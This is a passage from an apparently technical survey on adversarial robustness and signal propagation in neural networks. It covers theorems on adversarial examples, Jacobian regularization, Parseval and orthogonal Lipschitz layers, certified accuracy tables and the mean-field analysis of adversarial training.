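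The measure itself also fails to capture the effect of adversarial perturbations. The remaining term, $\sqrt{K/d}$, is the effect of a random perturbation on $K$ scores when the singular values of their Jacobian all equal one. For ten classes and 3,072 inputs, this effect is 0.057, while an attacker can achieve 1. Like any average over random directions, the measure can detect a departure from criticality but hardly distinguishes an isometric network from one with a few very large singular values.

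Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied worst-case perturbations in the lazy regime. Their networks have one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons, and training may move each neuron's incoming weights by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$. For inputs of length one in $d$ dimensions, a single gradient step of size about $1/\sqrt d$ reverses the prediction with high probability. This holds for all weights within the permitted distance at once, so no training method that stays within that distance, including adversarial training, can avoid it. For any distribution of such inputs, perturbations of this size cause errors on at least 90 percent of them.

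The theorem requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. If the unspecified constants are set to one, no width satisfies both limits until $d$ reaches about 3 million, so for ordinary images the result indicates the trend but does not strictly guarantee it. Wang and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that accuracy dropped sharply when the perturbation size reached about $1/\sqrt d$.

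### Which of these networks are isometric

ReLU networks with layers of equal width cannot reach isometry, but with very unequal widths, several of the networks in these theorems are isometric up to an overall scale.

In the lazy networks of Wang and colleagues, the hidden layer is much wider than the input. Scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, the Jacobian from the input to the hidden layer satisfies

$$J^TJ = \frac1m\sum_{\text{active } i} w_iw_i^T \approx \tfrac12 I,$$

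where $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$. About half of the neurons are active, and averaging over so many of them evens out the gains in different directions. All the singular values are therefore close to 0.71, with a relative spread of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. Lazy training moves the weights too little to disturb this, so these trained networks stay nearly isometric up to the hidden layer and still have adversarial examples at $1/\sqrt d$. The same averaging makes De Palma and colleagues' infinitely wide networks isometric up to scale if they are fully connected and have no biases.

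Layers that narrow sharply, as in Daniely and Schacham's theorem, have a similar effect. A Gaussian matrix with $k$ rows, $d$ columns and entries of variance $1/d$ has all its singular values within about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of one. Switching off half of the matrix's inputs mainly rescales these singular values to about 0.71. The few directions that reach the last hidden layer therefore all have nearly the same gain.

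| Result | Networks | Perturbation | Singular values of the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | ReLU, critical weights | Loss increase grows as $\sqrt d$ for a fixed change per pixel | Critical, but spread out at constant width |
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, sharply shrinking layers | About $\Vert x\Vert/\sqrt d$ is enough | Isometric up to scale |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, moderate differences in width | About $\Vert x\Vert/\sqrt d$ is enough | Any scale, spread out at constant width |
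| Montanari and Wu | General activations, any large width | Slightly more than $\Vert x\Vert/\sqrt d$ is enough | Depend on the widths and the activation |
| De Palma and colleagues | ReLU, infinite width | At least about $\Vert x\Vert/\sqrt d$ is necessary | Isometric up to scale if fully connected without biases |
| Daniely | Odd activations, any depth, fully connected first layer | About $\Vert x\Vert/\sqrt d$ is enough | Any, including orthogonal tanh networks |
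| Daniely and Mehalel | Smooth convolutional, fixed depth | About $\Vert x\Vert/\sqrt{N_0}$ is enough | Each convolution within a constant range |
| Wang and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer, lazy training | About $\Vert x\Vert/\sqrt d$ is enough | Isometric up to scale |

The rate is the same for isometric and non-isometric networks, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Changing only the spread of the singular values does not appear to move a random network out of this range.

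### What carries over to trained networks

A trained network differs from these examples because its readout is no longer random. Training aligns the scores with the data and can raise the margin far above $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ without increasing the slope. The theorems on untrained networks do not rule this out, so whether it happens has to be tested by experiment.

Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ was 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. Training had therefore increased the distance only modestly, if at all, over the $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ rate for random networks.

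De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained residual networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, measuring distances in $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute changes. Training hardly changed the median distance for MNIST images. For CIFAR-10 it reduced the distance by a factor of about three, so the trained networks were easier to fool than the random ones. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks may have relied on noise-like signals, since accuracy was 16 points lower on test images than on training images.

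The growth with input dimension also persists after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighboring pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but the sum of the absolute gradient components grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and vulnerability grew with it. The larger images contain no new information, and a network could have avoided the growth by averaging the copies, but the networks did not learn to do this without strong regularization.

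In the same experiments, the loss gradients shrank during training on the training images but grew on the test images, where they again scaled as $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues infer that away from its training data, a network may return to gradients like those it had at initialization. If so, good conditioning at initialization could still affect how a trained network responds to new images, but it would give slopes of order one, not close to zero.

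Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from their starting values. Their theorem rules out robustness only close to initialization, so a network can become robust if training changes its features enough. The initial singular values do not determine whether those changes enlarge the margins.

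## Constraining layers or Jacobians during training to resist attack

Some training methods control the singular values specifically to make a network harder to fool. A penalty on the Jacobian makes the scores less sensitive at the training inputs but doesn't guarantee this at other inputs. Layers that cannot stretch any vector, whatever their weights, limit the sensitivity at every input, so they provide certificates of robustness. Among these layers, exact isometries give the tightest bounds.

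### Penalizing the Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added a multiple of the Jacobian's Frobenius norm to the loss:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

This penalty is smallest when every singular value is zero, while an orthogonality penalty is smallest when they all equal one. The classification loss keeps the singular values large in directions that separate the classes, and the rest shrink. The penalty never raises a small singular value, so it makes the network less sensitive but not isometric.

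Jakubovitz and Giryes justify the penalty by showing that, to first order, the smallest perturbation that changes the class has length at least margin$/(\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F)$. This bound is looser than the safe radius based on the largest singular value, because $\|J\|_F$ is never smaller than $s_{\max}$. If ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the bound is smaller than that radius by a factor of 3.2.

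They applied the penalty in a second round of training, after the network had already become accurate, and tested the result with DeepFool. This attack treats the class boundary as flat, steps toward it, and repeats until the class changes. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the average perturbation needed to change the class from 1.2 to 3.4 percent of the image's norm, and adding adversarial training raised it to 6.0 percent. On MNIST, the penalty alone raised it from 21 to 34 percent. Clean accuracy rose from 88.8 to 89.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and fell from 99.1 to 98.4 percent on MNIST.

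The penalty acts only at the training images. On MNIST, the average Frobenius norm of the regularized network's Jacobian was 0.032 at the original images and 0.055 at the images DeepFool had altered, so the network was about 1.7 times as sensitive a short distance from the originals. The method also did less well against an attack that changes one pixel at a time. On MNIST, penalizing the gradient of the loss protected better against that attack.

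Computing $\|J\|_F$ exactly takes one backward pass per class. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* estimates it from a single random combination of the scores. Training with this penalty took about 1.3 times as much computation as training without it on MNIST, and at most twice as much in the other cases tried. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the norm from 32.9 to 1.1 with no loss of accuracy. Weight decay alone, which penalizes large weights, reduced it to 4.6.

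The regularized network also withstood PGD better than an adversarially trained one. However, the comparison was tilted in its favor, because the adversarial training used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.125.

### Parseval networks

*Parseval Networks*, from April 2017, was an early attempt to gain robustness from near-orthogonal weights. After each ordinary training step, the method applies a second update to the weights of every hidden layer:

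$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,WW^TW.$$

This is a small gradient step on the orthogonality penalty. Brau and colleagues point out that with $\beta = 1/2$ it would be a full step of the Newton–Schulz projection. The CIFAR experiments used $\beta = 0.0003$, so a singular value's small deviation from one takes about 1,700 steps, or four passes through the training data, to shrink to about a third of its size.

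Convolutions and skip connections need separate constraints. For a one-dimensional convolution over $k$ positions, the method makes the rows of the flattened kernel orthonormal and divides the output by $\sqrt k$, so the layer can shrink a signal but not stretch it. Skip connections compute $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)F(x)$, with a trainable $\alpha$ between zero and one, because the usual sum $x + F(x)$ can double a vector's length even if $F$ doesn't stretch its input.

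The main experiments used the fast gradient sign method to attack wide residual networks, which had 28 layers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 layers for SVHN. The table gives accuracy in percent for perturbations with a norm of about 1 and 2.2 percent of the image's norm.

| Data | Training | Clean | 1% attack | 2.2% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.6 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| | Orthogonal weights only | 95.8 | 78.8 | 61.4 |
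| | Full Parseval | 96.3 | 81.8 | 69.1 |
| | Standard, adversarial training | 95.5 | 86.8 | 84.9 |
| | Full Parseval, adversarial training | 96.1 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 79.7 | 44.6 | 34.5 |
| | Orthogonal weights only | 81.1 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| | Full Parseval | 80.7 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| | Standard, adversarial training | 79.2 | 56.7 | 51.8 |
| | Full Parseval, adversarial training | 80.2 | 58.9 | 39.6 |
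| SVHN | Standard | 98.4 | 92.7 | 88.1 |
| | Orthogonal weights only | 97.9 | 93.7 | 89.1 |
| | Full Parseval | 98.1 | 93.6 | 88.5 |

The full method helped most against the weaker attack, raising accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. Orthogonal weights alone helped less, and they lowered accuracy on both CIFAR sets against the stronger attack. Without the limit on skip connections, the blocks can still amplify a perturbation. Adversarial training alone did far better than the full method against the stronger attack. All these figures come from a single-step attack, so PGD would probably lower them.

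Parseval training spread the variance of the networks' internal signals across more dimensions. In the third hidden layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, 99 percent of the variance lay in 0.5 percent of the dimensions with weight decay, and in 82 percent with Parseval training.

### Why a cap on each layer is not enough

Parseval networks provide no certificates, because their weights are only approximately orthogonal and the last layer has only weight decay. The simplest way to enforce a strict limit is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch a vector. But this also scales down every other singular value. A wide square Gaussian matrix that preserves length on average has a largest singular value of about 2, so dividing by it halves the length of a typical vector. Ten such layers reduce a gradient to about a thousandth of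 its length or, with ReLU, to about 0.00003 of its length. The certificate is still valid, but the margins shrink too, and the first layers hardly learn.

Orthogonal weights keep the linear part of each layer from shrinking gradients, but ReLU still shrinks them by blocking some of their components. This limits what the network can compute. One example is $|x|$, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. A layer with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$. The MaxMin activation sorts this pair into $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a readout with weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ returns $|x|$. With ReLU instead of MaxMin, and weight vectors of length at most one, the best possible result is $|x|/2$.

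Anil, Lucas and Grosse therefore combined orthogonal weights with sorting activations in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, which makes the hidden layers exactly isometric at almost every input. Such a network is gradient-norm-preserving, so gradients reach the first layer without shrinking or growing. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants also no longer overestimates the constant of the whole network, so a loose bound does not weaken the certificate.

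They also proved that networks of this kind with suitable norm limits can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of one. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses $\ell_\infty$ distances and does not carry over directly to the $\ell_2$ distances that most certificates use.

ReLU can work if the layer has a skip connection. The convex potential layer (CPL) computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^T\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),$$

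where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$. With one input, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, which has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of one can approximate any such function with a single output.

### An orthogonal layer from the Cayley transform

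Gradient descent changes weights freely, so an ordinary step would destroy orthogonality. One solution is to train an unconstrained matrix $\theta$ and compute the orthogonal weights from it. The Cayley transform, which also appears in the orthogonal mixers of Sengupta and colleagues, does this in two steps:

$$A = \theta - \theta^T, \qquad W = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning $A^T = -A$, so $v^TAv = 0$ for every $v$. It follows that $v^T(I+A)v = \|v\|^2$, so $I+A$ maps no nonzero vector to zero and always has an inverse. Transposing $W$ swaps the signs of $A$, which gives

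$$W^TW = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1} = I,$$

because $I+A$ and $I-A$ commute. For example,

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 0.5 & 7\end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

$W$ is a rotation by 53 degrees. The diagonal of $\theta$ has no effect. Training adjusts $\theta$ by differentiating through both steps, and $W$ stays orthogonal throughout. After training, one can store $W$ and discard $\theta$.

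*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) notes that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices that map some nonzero vector $v$ to $-v$. In two dimensions, a rotation by 180 degrees would need infinitely large entries in $A$, and no choice of $A$ gives a reflection.

After a Fourier transform, a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges multiplies the channel vector at each spatial frequency by a separate complex matrix. Applying the Cayley transform to each matrix makes the whole convolution orthogonal. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 frequencies, so each layer needs about that many matrix inverses during training. The resulting kernel generally covers the whole image, so the layer also needs Fourier transforms at test time.

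### Skew-orthogonal, almost-orthogonal and block-reflector layers

Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) starts from the same kind of $A$ but uses the matrix exponential

$$\exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac12A^2 + \tfrac16A^3 + \dots,$$

which is also orthogonal. In practice the layer adds up only the first few terms, and each term takes another convolution, at test time as well. Cutting the series short can break the certificate. If $A$ turns a plane at rate $a$, the sum up to $A^2/2$ stretches vectors in that plane by $\sqrt{1+a^4/4}$. For $a = 1$ this is 1.12, and ten such layers could stretch a vector threefold. With more terms the error falls quickly, but it does not vanish.

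The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) avoids both inverses and series. It divides each column of $\theta$ by a number large enough to rule out stretching:

$$W = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j |\theta^T\theta|_{ij}.$$

Each diagonal entry of $D - \theta^T\theta$ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix therefore has no negative eigenvalues, so no singular value of $W$ exceeds one. The singular values all equal one only if the columns of $\theta$ are orthogonal.

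Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced the block-reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer:

$$W = I - 2V(V^TV)^{-1}V^T.$$

Here $V$ is a tall matrix. The layer reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is exactly orthogonal. The matrix that must be inverted has only as many rows and columns as $V$ has columns, usually half the number of channels. If $V$ were square, the layer would reverse every direction whatever the values in $V$, so training could not change it. A single layer can only reflect, but two in a row make a rotation.

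| Layer | Singular values | Gradients | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | All one | Preserved | A full inverse at each frequency |
| SOC | Near one, sometimes above | Nearly preserved | Several convolutions per layer, also at test time |
| AOL | At most one | Shrink unless the columns are orthogonal | Low |
| BRO | All one | Preserved | A smaller inverse at each frequency |

Lai and colleagues compared seven types of layer in the same basic design, with the same loss and extra training images from a generative model. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 was 78.3 percent with BRO, 78.2 with SOC and 77.7 with Cayley. It was 78.1 with ordinary convolutions and a penalty on their estimated Lipschitz constants, so exact orthogonality brought only a small gain over controlling each layer's largest singular value. The networks had at most 12 of these layers, too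 few for large differences in gradient size to build up, and memory limits restricted the Cayley network to six.

*Orthogonium* (2025) offers many of these layers in a single software library for PyTorch.

### Why signals fade in some 1-Lipschitz networks

A network built from almost-orthogonal layers can lose its signal before training starts. Suppose $\theta$ is a square matrix of $N^2$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The diagonal entries of $\theta^T\theta$ are then close to $\sigma^2$. Each off-diagonal entry has an average magnitude of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, which is small, but a row has $N-1$ of them. Adding up the row gives

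$$D_{ii} \approx \sigma^2\Big(1+\sqrt{2N/\pi}\Big), \qquad \text{mean squared singular value of } W \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2N/\pi}}.$$

For $N = 1{,}000$ the mean squared singular value is 0.038, so each layer shrinks a typical vector to about a fifth of its length. Ten layers reduce it to about $8\times10^{-8}$ of its original length. Wider layers make the shrinkage worse, and larger initial weights, the usual remedy for fading signals, have no effect because $\sigma$ cancels out.

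The remedy is to start with an orthogonal $\theta$. Then $\theta^T\theta = I$, so $D = I$ and the layer begins as an exact isometry. But the isometry is easily lost. If $\theta$ has 1,000 columns of length one, inner products of only 0.001 between them double $D$ and shrink a typical vector by about 30 percent.

A skip connection also helps. The SLL layer computes $x - 2\theta D^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^Tx+b)$ with the same $D$. For the same Gaussian $\theta$ and no biases, $D$ is large, so the second term is small and the layer shrinks a typical vector by only about 4 percent. Training can also correct a poor initialization. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that experiments have shown AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

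### Orthogonal weights in a billion-parameter network

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson update the orthogonal weights directly instead of recomputing them from a free matrix. They remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality, which leaves a small skew-symmetric matrix $\Delta$, and replace $W$ with $W\exp(\Delta)$. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's series are enough. For the smallest steps they stop at $\Delta^2/2$, and by the formula above, the error in any singular value is then below about $2\times10^{-7}$. To keep these errors from accumulating, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

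The LipNeXt network has no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions) and rotates them back. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Each step preserves the length of small changes, so the stack of blocks has dynamical isometry throughout training, apart from rounding and truncation errors. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

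The paper justifies the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem holds if the image is at least $2k-1$ positions wide for a kernel of width $k$, which covers most practical cases. It can fail on smaller images. For example, the kernel $(2/3, 2/3, -1/3)$ also preserves length on three positions. Delta-orthogonal kernels also put all their weight at one position, but only at initialization.

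Isometry made deep networks trainable, but the added depth helped only a little. On 400 ImageNet classes, with a fixed width of 2,048, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.4 percent with 8 layers to 26.9 percent with 64, then stopped improving at 128. ISONet also stopped gaining from depth, at about 34 layers. Width helped more, raising certified accuracy at 32 layers from 22.9 to 30.0 percent as it grew from 1,024 to 4,096, with no sign of leveling off.

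### Certified accuracy and the remaining gap

The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three $\ell_2$ radii, in percent. BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers. "Generated" means that training included images from a generative model.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
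| | AOL (2022) | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| | BRONet, generated | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt, generated | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| | LipNeXt, generated | 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
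| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | BRONet, generated | 86M | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. A 64-million-parameter version certified 71.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, only 0.6 points more than BRONet. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter version had more than 20 times as many parameters as the BRONet trained with generated images, and beat it by 0.5 points.

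The radii are small. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.5 percent of the length of a typical CIFAR-10 image, or 0.65 brightness levels if the attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount. A LipNeXt model trained for a radius of 1 certified 22.4 percent of ImageNet images at that radius.

How far constrained networks trail unconstrained ones in clean accuracy depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, they now come within about 3 points of the standard network in the Parseval experiments, which reached 95.6 percent. That standard network reached 79.7 percent on CIFAR-100, 16 points more than LipNeXt. On ImageNet, the 101-layer ResNet that Qi and colleagues trained reached 77.4 percent, 20 points more than LipNeXt.

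In exchange, the constrained networks' scores change slowly as the input changes. Brau and colleagues compared two networks near one CIFAR-10 image. An unconstrained ResNet had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of one had a margin of about 0.34, which guaranteed that no perturbation smaller than 0.24 could change its prediction.

Transformers have not closed the gap, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The attention weights depend on products of token vectors, so attention's slope can grow without limit as the inputs grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

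Randomized smoothing certifies predictions without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the safe radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate, since averaging over the noise limits how fast $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change.

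The vote takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, compared with one for a Lipschitz certificate. Because the probabilities are estimates, the certificate can be wrong, typically less than 0.1 percent of the time. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson adopted the radius of 1 from work on smoothing but did not report smoothing accuracies next to their own, so their results do not show how much accuracy is lost by requiring a deterministic guarantee.

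Software errors can also make Lipschitz certificates wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Tobler, Syeda and Murray that found exploitable errors in a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images as safe at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. One danger is stopping power iteration too early, which inflates the certified radius. LipNeXt does not rely on power iteration, but it trains with 16-bit numbers that keep only two or three significant digits, so its guarantee depends on how well rounding errors are controlled.

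### Where the lost accuracy goes

Lai and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to limited capacity. They prove a lower bound on the training loss that rises as the network's Rademacher complexity (its ability to fit random labels) falls. They then show that this complexity is at most the Lipschitz constant times the average input length, divided by the target margin. For a Lipschitz constant of one, CIFAR-10 images about 28 long and a target margin of 0.2, this upper bound is 140, but the complexity of a loss between zero and one cannot exceed one. The argument therefore doesn't show that a Lipschitz constant of one limits the fit at realistic margins.

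Béthune and colleagues argued in 2022 that a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of one can in principle fit any decision boundary. For two classes, the score can be the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score never changes faster than the input, and its sign gives the right class everywhere. It is also the ideal certificate, because its absolute value equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. More simply, dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves its decisions unchanged, so the constraint limits the margins but not which decisions are possible.

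A particular architecture may still be unable to represent the function the task requires. The approximation theorems cover networks with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of none for networks with several. Training may also fail to find the function, and whether it succeeds depends heavily on the choice of loss.

Suppose a constrained ten-class network gives the correct class a score 0.3 above all the others. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives that class only a 13 percent probability. The cross-entropy is 2.04, not far below the 2.30 of a random guess, so the loss still rewards enlarging margins that are already sufficient. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 raises the probability to 98 percent, so training can focus on the images that the network still gets wrong. A higher temperature tends to give larger certified radii but lower clean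 accuracy. Many losses also subtract an offset from the correct class's score, often $\sqrt2$ times the target radius, so that the network must reach the required margin.

The strongest evidence for the role of the loss comes from the two largest LipNeXt models on ImageNet, which have the same architecture and Lipschitz constraint. The one trained for a radius of 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0 percent, and the one trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0 percent. The 16-point difference must come from the training settings, chiefly the target radius.

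Better losses have recovered only part of the gap. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss gives less weight to images that already have large margins. It raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 36.4 to 37.6 percent at a radius of 36/255 and from 17.5 to 19.6 percent at 108/255, and it raised clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

Adding training data helped more. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 points at 36/255 and 12 at 108/255. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt beyond a certain size improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy. So at least on CIFAR-10, a good part of the missing certified accuracy is due to a shortage of training images.

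## What adversarial training does to signal propagation

Adversarial training pushes down the singular values of a network's Jacobian because a smaller Jacobian lowers the training loss. It sets no explicit limit on them, unlike certified networks, which limit them by design. In a deep plain network, this pressure can weaken the gradients until the network stops learning.

### The adversarial loss of a random network

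*Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) analyses how adversarial training affects signal propagation in wide random networks. Their activation functions have one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, as ReLU does. The networks have $L$ trainable layers of width $N$ between two fixed random matrices, one mapping the $d$ inputs to width $N$ and the other mapping the last trainable layer to the $K$ outputs.

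They proved that at any fixed input, the entries of the Jacobian are independent Gaussians with variance $\omega^L/d$. In a plain network, $\omega = \alpha\sigma_w^2$, where $\alpha$ is the mean squared slope. Earlier sections call this quantity $\chi$. In a residual network, $\omega = 1 + \alpha\sigma_w^2$. For ReLU, $\alpha$ is 1/2.

Their adversarial loss is the largest change that an attack can cause in the outputs:

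$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \max_{\|\eta\|_p\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|_q \;\le\; \epsilon\,\beta\,\omega^{L/2}.$$

Training minimizes the sum of this loss and the usual classification loss. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, is similar, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues minimizes the classification loss on perturbed inputs.

The constant $\beta$ depends on the two norms. If the attacker can change every input by $\epsilon$, one output can move by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $d$ Jacobian entries. At $\omega = 1$ these values average $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, so $\beta = \sqrt{2d/\pi}$, which is 22.3 for MNIST. The bound grows exponentially with depth if $\omega > 1$ and shrinks exponentially if $\omega < 1$.

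The proof by Kumano and colleagues has a gap, because it uses the distribution of the Jacobian at one input to bound the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, derived that maximum for very wide networks with one output and no biases. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks on a network with $L$ layers, the maximum exceeds the typical value by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\ln L}$, up to a constant factor. This expression is about 2 for 20 layers. For $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of absolute changes, the bound of Kumano and colleagues shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, but the true maximum does not shrink. Their formula is therefore better treated as an estimate for a typical input and a small perturbation. In simulations of three-layer networks with 40,000 neurons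 per layer, the formula was close to the losses that attacks achieved.

### How the weights shrink

Kumano and colleagues then treat the bound as the loss and follow gradient descent with very small steps. Since $\omega$ depends on the sum of the squared weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight itself:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial W} = \frac{\epsilon\alpha\beta}{N}\,\omega^{L/2-1}\,W.$$

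Adversarial training thus acts like weight decay. If the weights stay Gaussian and independent, and the classification loss has no average effect on their variance, a network that starts at $\omega = 1$ follows

$$\sigma_w^2(t) \approx \Big(1-\frac{\epsilon\alpha\beta}{N}\,t\Big)\,\sigma_w^2(0),$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The rate should be twice as high, because the derivation drops a factor of 2 when it squares the updated weight. The variances measured in ten-layer networks nevertheless followed the published line early in training. Perhaps the attacks fell short of the bound, or the classification loss partly opposed the shrinkage.

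A critical plain network cannot absorb any such decrease. As soon as $\omega$ drops below one, the mean squared gradient at the first layer is only $\omega^L$ times that at the last. Kumano and colleagues consider the network untrainable once this ratio falls below some small $m$, which according to the linear formula happens at

$$T = \frac{(1-m^{1/L})\,N}{\epsilon\alpha\beta}.$$

For deep networks, $T$ is roughly proportional to $N/L$, so doubling the depth $L$ requires doubling the width $N$ to keep $T$ the same.

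A residual network avoids this problem because $1+\alpha\sigma_w^2$ cannot fall below one. As its weights shrink, its blocks approach the identity. If the branches are too large at the start and gradients explode, adversarial training helps by shrinking them.

The linear formula overstates how quickly gradients vanish in plain networks. The paper also contains the exact solution of its equation,

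$$\omega(t) = \Big(1+\big(\tfrac L2-1\big)\frac{\epsilon\alpha\beta}{N}\,t\Big)^{-1/(L/2-1)},$$

in which the shrinkage slows down, because a smaller Jacobian also means a smaller adversarial loss. For 20 layers, when the linear formula gives a squared-gradient ratio of 0.0001, the exact solution gives 0.04, or 0.01 with the missing factor of 2 restored. The gradient at the first layer is then still a tenth as long as at the last. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the change correctly but does not prove that gradients vanish in the early period it covers.

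### Experiments on MNIST

Kumano and colleagues trained ReLU networks of many widths and depths on MNIST, starting from critical weights. Plain networks of every size reached high training accuracy with standard training, but deep and narrow ones failed to fit the training data with adversarial training. At 20 layers, a network of width 256 failed and one of width 512 succeeded. Residual networks fit the data under adversarial training even when they were deep and narrow.

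The main text gives the perturbation limit as $\epsilon = 0.3$, but the appendix gives 0.1 for a companion set of results, and the formula for $T$ fits 0.1 better. Kumano and colleagues found that the line for $T = 160$ with $m = 0.0001$ roughly separates success from failure. At 20 layers, this line is at a width of about 480 if $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is between the two widths above. If $\epsilon = 0.3$, the line is at about 1,450, so the network of width 512 should have failed.

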